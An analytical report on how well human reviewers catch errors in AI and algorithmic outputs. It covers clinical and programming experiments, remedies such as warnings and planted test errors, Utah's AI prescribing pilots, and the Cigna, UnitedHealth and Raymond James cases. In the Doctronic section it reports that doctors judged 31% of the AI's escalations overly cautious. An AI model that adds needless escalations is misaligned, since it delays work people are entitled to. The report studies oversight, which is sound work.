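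Gaudeul and colleagues found that even when a program graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. The program's influence was therefore fairly weak, but it was enough to reverse the direction of gender discrimination.

EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that oversight alone is insufficient and may even perpetuate discrimination. The first claim is well supported, but the second depends on what oversight is compared with. Because the professionals followed the generic program so loosely, letting it decide alone would presumably have produced more discrimination against women than they did. Their independence also reduced the benefit of the fair program.

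In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Reviewers who are told only that a system may discriminate still do not know when to override it. A bank could give more useful guidance by telling loan officers which factors they must disregard, and then comparing approval rates across groups.

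### How rarity, workload and time affect detection

Errors are much more common in most of these experiments than in a working system, because researchers need enough of them to measure anything.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Share of items with errors | Errors missed | Language model output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care doctors | 22% | 65% to 75% | Yes |
| Spitzer and colleagues, brief advice | 24 radiologists | 25% | 25% to 31% | Yes |
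| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 Python users | 33% hidden, 33% visible | 61% of hidden faults | Yes |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 30% | 55% to 80% | No, simulated advice on mammograms |

These tasks differ too much for anyone to rank the groups of reviewers. But if only 1% or 2% of the answers from a bank's model are wrong, the bank's reviewers may miss a larger share of the errors than they would in a laboratory.

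People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Researchers have documented this prevalence effect in radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students' miss rate rose as cancerous cells became rarer. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of those on average.

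A reviewer can show this effect without being bored or lazy. Suppose a loan officer notices an odd phrase in a model's answer, and that phrase is ten times as common in wrong answers as in correct ones. If half of all answers are wrong, there is a 91% chance that this one is. If 2% are wrong, the chance is only 17%. An officer who rejects answers only when they are more likely wrong than right would reject the answer in the first case and approve it in the second, even though the phrase is the same. Lowering the threshold for rejection would catch more errors but create more false alarms.

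None of the language model experiments described here varied how common errors were, so the prevalence effect for model-written text is inferred from studies of images. Dissanayake and colleagues report weak evidence that the effect applies to text. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. This suggests that one success can restore trust, although only six people worked through the second sequence.

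If the effect does apply, improving the model will help less than expected. Suppose a new version of BankGPT cuts the errors in 10,000 answers from 200 to 100, but the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 40% because they see errors less often. The number of missed errors then falls from 80 to 60, when it would have fallen to 40 had reviewers kept catching 60%. Customers are still better off, but reviewers now catch 40 errors instead of 120.

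The evidence on workload also comes mostly from older settings, such as patent examiners with fewer hours per application and people monitoring automation while doing other tasks. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. This is worrying for legal and financial work, where checking one sentence can mean reading a whole contract.

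In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, AI users admitted to accepting work with less scrutiny when they were in a hurry. In the experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Longer reviews may have revealed more faults, but fixing a fault also takes time, so the difference doesn't show whether extra time helped people find them. To test that, researchers would have to randomly give some reviewers less time, which none of these studies did.

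Having plenty of time is not enough for reviewers to catch model errors reliably. The doctors in the 2025 trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and the radiologists had no time limit. A bank's reviewers are unlikely to do better with 29 seconds per answer.

### Tests of remedies

Some of the best evidence supports warnings that point to particular outputs. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 doctors with AI training to diagnose six cases with or without a warning system (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). All the doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Those in the warning group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The scores were based on ratings by three language models from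 different families.

The group with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Qazi and colleagues tested both kinds of information together, so the gain could come from either one. They also planted the errors, whereas in ordinary use the rating models may make the same mistakes as ChatGPT and show a green light beside them. A doctor who trusts the light might then check less than a doctor without one.

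Explanations have a more mixed record. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists spotting errors in the reasoning more easily, but their figures only partly support that claim. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists agreed with GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the brief answer. Much of the gain seems to have come instead from GPT-4 being right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases against 75%) and from radiologists rejecting fewer of its correct diagnoses.

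When GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, the list did harm if the first choice was wrong. Radiologists agreed with that choice in 63% to 80% of such cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can seem complete and discourage people from considering other options. Loan officers could get the same impression from a list of suitable mortgages.

Links to sources might help reviewers more than explanations, because a reviewer can check a source independently of the model. None of these experiments isolated the effect of links. The programming results suggest that links would not always help, since some participants had evidence of the error on their screens and did not recognise it.

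Planted test cases can change reviewers' behaviour as well as measure it. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled cell images were cancerous. The platform mixed test images in with these and told people afterwards whether they had labelled the test images correctly. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the test images were cancerous than when 20% were, probably because they got used to finding them.

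In the same experiment, asking reviewers for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. A reviewer who thinks an answer has a 30% chance of being wrong would approve it if forced to choose, but the bank can send every answer rated above 20% for a second look. It can also use test cases to correct the reviewers' estimates. If half of the test answers that reviewers rated at 30% are wrong, the bank should treat a rating of 30% as 50%.

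The closest evidence on feedback for language model output again comes from the experiment with programmers. After three tasks, the researchers showed them which of their solutions had failed. The share of hidden faults they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Every participant received the feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

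Making reviewers decide before they see the model's suggestion keeps it from influencing their first judgement, but may also make good suggestions less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. Doctors who have already settled on a diagnosis may be as reluctant to abandon it as others are to overrule the software.

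A second reviewer can help a lot or not at all, depending on how the organisation combines the two opinions. If two reviewers each catch 60% of 200 errors independently, and either can reject an answer, together they miss 32 errors instead of the 80 that one reviewer would miss, but false alarms rise from 490 to about 956. Real reviewers often miss the same errors, so the true gain would be smaller.

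A group that decides by majority vote can miss more rare errors than a single reviewer. When Epping and colleagues combined seven students' judgements of each image, the groups did better than individuals in most conditions. But when only 10% of cells were cancerous, the majority missed more of them than the average student did. If each person is more likely than not to miss an error, adding votes makes the wrong verdict more likely. An organisation that wants to catch rare errors should look more closely whenever one reviewer objects.

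The table estimates how much reviewer time each remedy would take at a bank whose reviewers spend three minutes on each of 100 answers, or five hours in total. These times were calculated, not measured in the experiments.

| Remedy | Extra reviewer time | Assumption | Evidence from language model output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-light warning | 8 minutes | Five seconds per answer | Yes |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 52 minutes | 126 extra words per answer, as in the radiology experiment | Yes |
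| Planted errors | 69 minutes | 23 planted errors raise the share of wrong answers from 2% to about 20% | No, cell images |
| Probability instead of yes or no | 8 minutes | Five seconds per answer | No, cell images |
| Second reviewer | 5 hours | Both read every answer | No, cell images |
| Deciding first | 16 hours 40 minutes | Ten minutes to work out each answer unaided | No, earlier diagnostic software |

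Warnings look like the best value, but they require several more models to rate every answer. A bank could reserve the expensive remedies for a small share of its work, for example by sending a second reviewer only the answers that affect customers in arrears.

### Do oversight duties give false assurance?

Ben Green (2022) argued that rules requiring human oversight give false assurance, because people often cannot do what the rules expect of them. A bank, for example, can cite its reviewers as a reason to trust a system whose errors they rarely catch. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight can work under certain conditions. According to a summary by Gaube and colleagues, these include that the overseer understands enough to recognise when to intervene and has enough control to do so.

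The experiments mostly support Green's objection to treating a reviewer's presence as a safeguard in itself. All the participants could reject the AI's work. The doctors also had medical degrees and training in evaluating AI output, and the programmers knew that the automatic check was incomplete. Many participants still missed serious errors, although on paper many of them would satisfy a law that requires competent, trained overseers with the authority to override, such as Article 14 of the AI Act together with the deployer's duties.

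The results show that human review has some value. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 39% of the hidden faults, none of which would have been fixed without them. The share ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Expertise and well-aimed checks helped, as did warnings in the 2026 trial. Sterz and colleagues are therefore right that conditions matter, but an organisation cannot confirm from a job description that its reviewers understand enough.

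Walter (2023) concludes from earlier research that organisations should rely on human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in that particular use. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, calls for these tests to be compulsory. It accepts that oversight sometimes works, citing child welfare experts in the UK who corrected bad algorithmic advice. But in its authors' experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

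A compulsory test would address Green's objection better than another general duty to be competent, if it resembles the real work. The planted errors should include mistakes the model has made before, be as rare as the reviewers' time allows, and appear while reviewers are working at their normal pace. The bank should also count false alarms, or reviewers could pass by rejecting nearly everything.

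If the bank plants 100 such errors and its reviewers catch 60, their true hit rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 69%. At those rates, they would miss about 62 to 100 of the 200 errors in a set of 10,000 answers. If the bank cannot accept 100 wrong answers reaching customers, it should improve the model or narrow what BankGPT may answer before it relies on those reviewers.

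## What deployed systems and failed reviews show

Reviewers in a live service deal with real customers, and usually nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong. Two prescribing pilots in Utah show how an organisation can reduce human review in stages as it gains confidence in an AI system.

### Staged review in Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets companies apply for temporary relief from state rules so they can test AI services. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. Patients upload photographs of their faces and answer questions about their health, and the service refers severe cases to a doctor.

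According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, doctors review the AI's recommendations for the first 100 patients before a pharmacy receives them, and its prescriptions for roughly the next 500 patients after it issues them. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, counts prescriptions instead of patients and ends the second stage at the 500th prescription. Doctors then check a weekly sample, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

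These differences matter to an auditor because a patient who needs three prescriptions counts once under one method and three times under the other. The binding version is the safety protocol attached to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which the parties can amend only in writing. The agreement bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service and allows the company to share data with state-vetted outside auditors.

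An earlier pilot by the company Doctronic is a better source of results than Nolla's, which began only recently. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI has handled requests to renew existing prescriptions from licensed professionals. It covers about 190 common drugs, including blood thinners and antidepressants, but no controlled substances. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after the AI makes it. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

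The table estimates the work in each stage, assuming one prescription per patient and five minutes per review. The last column applies the rule of three to the cases reviewed so far, using Sunil's figure of 500 for Nolla.

| Stage | Cases in this stage | Doctors' time | If reviewers have found no errors so far, the error rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, before issue | 100 | 8 hours | 3% |
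| Nolla, after issue | 400 | 33 hours | 0.6% |
| Doctronic, before issue | 250 | 21 hours | 1.2% |
| Doctronic, after issue | 1,000 | 83 hours | 0.24% |

One doctor could do all of Nolla's compulsory reviews in about a week. Finding no errors in 500 reviews would be reassuring, but the error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 600 wrong prescriptions in 100,000. That limit assumes that doctors recognise every error. If they caught only a third, as the doctors checking AI-drafted messages did in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, the error rate could be as high as about 1.8%.

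A doctor who reads a prescription the day after it was issued also cannot see a reaction that starts three weeks later. Nolla's weekly check-ins with patients could reveal some of these reactions. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, told KSL that the company's monthly reports include the number of patients and any outcomes it has observed.

### What Doctronic's first results show

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of the Doctronic pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor, for instance because the patient needed new laboratory tests. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the remaining 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

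A second doctor then reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended cases.

The 97% figure is less informative than the 91%, because the second review could only raise the agreement rate. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor accepted 91 and queried nine, and the second doctor accepted about six of those nine. Nobody reviewed the 91 accepted renewals again, so a mistake the first doctor missed would still count as agreement. Doctronic could correct this with blind re-review of a random sample of accepted renewals.

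The 9% is not an error rate either, because doctors differ in how much information they want before renewing a drug, and some of the first reviewers may have been too careful. The Utah Department of Commerce's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* gives Doctronic's ratings of the possible harm in cases where its AI and the doctors disagreed. About three months into the pilot, the ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The state acknowledges on the same page that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

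Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews, and the company has a commercial interest in the result. The American College of Physicians urged Utah's medical licensing board to oppose automatic renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe and effective. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises a commentary in which Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, credited the pilot with meaningful safeguards. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has since begun an independent review.

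The licensing board objected more strongly. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after its launch. They argued that a renewal requires fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions. The state pointed out in its reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation.

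They were still doing so in July, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), although the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. If Doctronic was keeping to the agreement's limit of 250 patients, it had received fewer than two new patients a day, so its doctors had plenty of time for each case. Their agreement rate may not predict how well they would review at a much higher volume.

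### Pass marks, tuning and named prescribers

The Doctronic agreement lists what the company must measure in each stage, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score. A later Utah pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients, does set one. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that doctors must agree with more than 98% of the AI's first 250 renewals before the pilot can proceed. Doctronic's figures of 91% and 97% both fall below that threshold.

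A pass mark of this kind lets an outsider check whether the company was entitled to reduce its reviews. But Legion could pass with four disagreements in 250 even if the true disagreement rate were as high as about 3.6%. Doctors who approve renewals by reflex would also help the company pass.

Public descriptions of Doctronic's review stages do not match the agreement. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors will sample 10% of cases in the second stage, but the agreement requires them to review every decision for 1,000 patients. Fortune (2026) reports a first stage of 250 reviews for each category of medication, which would require far more reviews than a stage of 250 patients in total. The parties may have changed the plan, or someone may have described it loosely. A dated record of each change of stage, including the rule then in force and who approved the change, would show whether the plan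 changed.

In the final stage, doctors would spend most of their review time on escalated cases rather than sampled ones. If Doctronic received 10,000 requests a month and continued to escalate 28% of them, doctors would spend about 233 hours on the 2,800 escalated cases. Sampling 5% to 10% of the other 7,200 would take 30 to 60 hours. The total is about a third of the 833 hours that full review would require, but it would still take two doctors working full time.

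This gives the company a reason to escalate less. Removing the 31% of escalations that doctors considered overly cautious would save about 72 hours a month. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state's office wrote that it welcomes overcaution in a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it. The office has good reason to wait, because tuning changes the system that doctors tested.

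Doctronic promised in the agreement to log every decision point in its AI system and make the log available for review. It must also report to the state each month how many requests were accepted and how many were refused, how many of each were reviewed by doctors, and how often the doctors agreed. The agreement does not require the company to report how long a doctor spent on a case.

In one clause, the state agreed not to discipline a provider who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. A prescription can therefore carry the name of a doctor who never read it, and this could mislead an investigator. Doctronic must tell pharmacists that the renewal came from an AI, which reduces the confusion, but an investigator would need the review log to see whether the named doctor had looked at the case.

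### How doctors use drafted messages and notes

Many more clinicians use language models to draft text than to prescribe. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia et al., 2024) describes a five-week trial at Stanford's health system in which a model drafted replies to patients' messages. Clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts. They reported feeling less burdened and exhausted, but the time they spent on replies did not change.

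*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) reports that doctors at the University of California San Diego who had access to drafts spent about 22% more time reading messages. Their replies were about 18% longer, and they did not answer any faster. The extra reading time may be a good sign, since a doctor has to read a draft to check it. But a health system that expected saved time to cover the cost of the software would not have seen those savings.

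Ambient scribes, models that listen to a consultation and draft the visit note, have saved doctors some time. The Permanente Medical Group in California reported in 2025 that 7,260 of its physicians had used scribes in about 2.6 million visits over 63 weeks. It estimated a total saving of 15,791 hours, or about 22 seconds a visit. The estimate came from comparing users with non-users, who may have differed in other ways.

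*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles were assigned to one of two scribes or to neither. One scribe reduced the time spent on each note by about 9.5% compared with the control group, and the other made no clear difference. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits and reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant mistakes.

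None of these figures shows how carefully doctors checked the text. A low edit rate is especially ambiguous:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts, out of 1,000 | 20 | 100 |
| Share of faults that doctors correct | 100% | 20% |
| Drafts edited | 20 | 20 |
| Faulty drafts that reach patients or records | 0 | 80 |

Both hospitals would report an edit rate of 2%, but a perfect blind re-review of 100 accepted drafts would find no faults at Hospital A and about eight at Hospital B.

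The share of drafts that clinicians use has the same weakness. Stanford's clinicians left about 80% of drafts unused. They may have read those drafts and judged them inadequate, or preferred to write their own replies without reading them. To find out which, a health system would have to record whether the clinician opened each draft and ask for a reason in a small sample of cases.

### A bank's assistant with millions of conversations

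Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence, announced in February 2024 that its OpenAI-based customer service assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. These made up two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents.

Reading all 2.3 million of the Klarna assistant's monthly conversations, at three minutes each, would take 115,000 hours. That is a month's work for about 720 people, so full review would have used up the whole staff saving. A 1% sample would take 1,150 hours, or about seven people, and would leave more than 2.2 million conversations unread. Klarna's announcement included the number of agents whose work the assistant did, but not the number of people who checked that work.

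Klarna used other measures of quality, reporting that customer satisfaction matched that of human agents and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. These measures are useful because they cover far more conversations than people could read. However, they can miss wrong answers, because a customer who is confidently told the wrong thing about a refund may be satisfied and have no reason to ask again. In 2025, Klarna's chief executive said that the company's focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human agent.

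### Seconds per claim at Cigna

The best-known allegations that human review was largely nominal involve health insurers. The two systems described here did not use language models, but how people supervised them is relevant to any system that produces more recommendations than its reviewers can read.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by the US insurer Cigna. The software checked whether the tests and procedures on a claim were on Cigna's list of those acceptable for the diagnosis. If they were not, the claim went to a company doctor, who could refuse payment on medical grounds. According to internal records that the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

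At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors did not open the patient's file and could sign off 50 refusals in about ten seconds. One doctor reportedly refused about 60,000 claims in a month.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx uses simple sorting technology rather than AI, speeds up payment for common procedures, and does not deny anyone care because the review happens after treatment. However, a patient whose claim Cigna refuses may have to pay for that treatment. If the matching rule was accurate, many of the refusals may have been correct under the terms of the insurance. Even then, a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim signed it without exercising medical judgement.

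Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, arguing that state law and their insurance plans entitled them to a real review by a doctor. In March 2025, the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue, without deciding whether Cigna had wrongly refused anyone's claim.

The record that exposed the practice contained only a count of decisions and the time doctors spent on them. Cigna had the timing data too, so its managers could have made the same calculation.

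### Predicted lengths of care at UnitedHealth

The dispute over UnitedHealth is about pressure on reviewers rather than their speed. UnitedHealth's private Medicare plans, which insure mainly people over 65, used its subsidiary naviHealth to manage care in nursing homes and rehabilitation centres. NaviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need this care by comparing the patient with a database of earlier patients.

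The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used the predictions in place of doctors' judgement, ended payment while patients still needed care, and disciplined staff who departed from the predictions. The news outlet STAT had reported that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length.

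A target like that would make the staff's authority to override the program almost meaningless. If the program predicts 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Staff could disagree about a particular patient, but anyone who often did so would miss the target. Their logged decisions would closely match the program's predictions, and somebody who did not know about the target might take this as evidence that the predictions were accurate.

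UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It describes the program as a guide that helps families and care providers plan, and says its medical directors decide on coverage under Medicare's criteria. In February 2025, the judge dismissed five of the seven claims, mostly because federal Medicare law overrides them. The judge allowed the other two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, to continue. They rest on the promise in the company's insurance documents that clinicians would make these decisions.

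The complaint alleges that the program has a 90% error rate because patients who appealed won about nine times out of ten. But it also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so the rate may not apply to refusals in general. Out of 10,000 refusals, there would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,982 refusals could nearly all be right if only the patients with the strongest cases appealed, or mostly wrong if sick and elderly people found it too hard to appeal. An independent doctor could narrow this range by reading a random sample of 300 refusals that nobody had appealed.

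A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its process. The increase justifies an investigation, but it does not show which refusals were wrong or whether nH Predict caused them.

### Too few people for the flagged emails

The evidence about reviewer capacity is clearer in the securities industry. In December 2017, FINRA fined the broker-dealer Raymond James Financial Services $2 million for failing to adequately supervise its brokers' email. The firm used software to flag messages containing certain words and phrases, and a team read the flagged messages. FINRA found that the list of words and phrases was poorly designed to detect misconduct the firm had reason to expect, and that the firm had understaffed the review team even as the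 volume of email grew substantially.

As a result, millions of emails received no meaningful review over about nine years. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings, and FINRA required it to check a selection of the old emails for violations. If the firm had kept only the flagged messages, nobody could have found out what the word list had missed.

The different failures called for different evidence:

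| Case | Reported or alleged failure | Evidence that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Doctors signed refusals without reading files | Number of decisions and time per decision |
| UnitedHealth | Targets discouraged staff from departing from predictions | Internal targets and results of appeals |
| Raymond James | Software flagged the wrong messages, and too few people read them | The word list, the volume of email and the size of the team |

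An audit trail of individual approvals would have contained only the first kind of evidence. Performance targets, staffing levels and screening rules are usually in other files, so an organisation that wants to prove its oversight works should keep dated copies of those too.

### What surveys and inspections find

Scandals attract attention because something went badly wrong, so they do not show how common poor review is. Surveys cover more organisations but rely on self-reporting.

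In November 2024, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate UK financial firms, published a survey of AI use. Of the 118 firms that answered, 75% already used AI. About 55% of their uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Almost half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had supplied it.

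The 2% figure suggests that people remain involved in almost all uses, but it doesn't measure how closely they review outputs. A firm whose staff approve each output in two seconds could truthfully give the same answer as one whose staff spend ten minutes. The survey also predates most current AI agents, so the share of autonomous uses has probably grown.

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed responses from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 survey. About 65% used predictive models, most of which were not language models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested for bias. Many hospitals were therefore asking doctors to supervise software that had not been tested on local patients, without local results to show them which kinds of error to look for.

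Inspections can be more reliable than surveys, but only if the inspectors know which records should exist. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits and found 18.

The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer uses no such tool, reasons that its recruiters always make the final decision, or is ignoring the law. A rule that exempts companies because a person is involved, as California's does, will cause the same difficulty unless companies must record why they consider themselves exempt.

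An organisation can estimate how many errors nobody found by having two people review the same outputs without seeing each other's verdicts. Surveys and inspections of records cannot count these errors. If one doctor finds 20 errors in a set of notes and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists, the second doctor found half of the errors that the first did. If the second doctor also found about half of all the errors, the total is about twice 15, or 30. The two doctors found 25 between them, so about 5 remain.

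The estimate is too low if both doctors tend to miss the same errors, which is likely when the evidence for those errors is hard to find. In an extreme case, both might find the same 15 obvious mistakes and conclude that none were left. Adding a reviewer who has different information, such as a pharmacist who can see which drugs the patient actually collected, makes it less likely that all the reviewers will miss the same errors.
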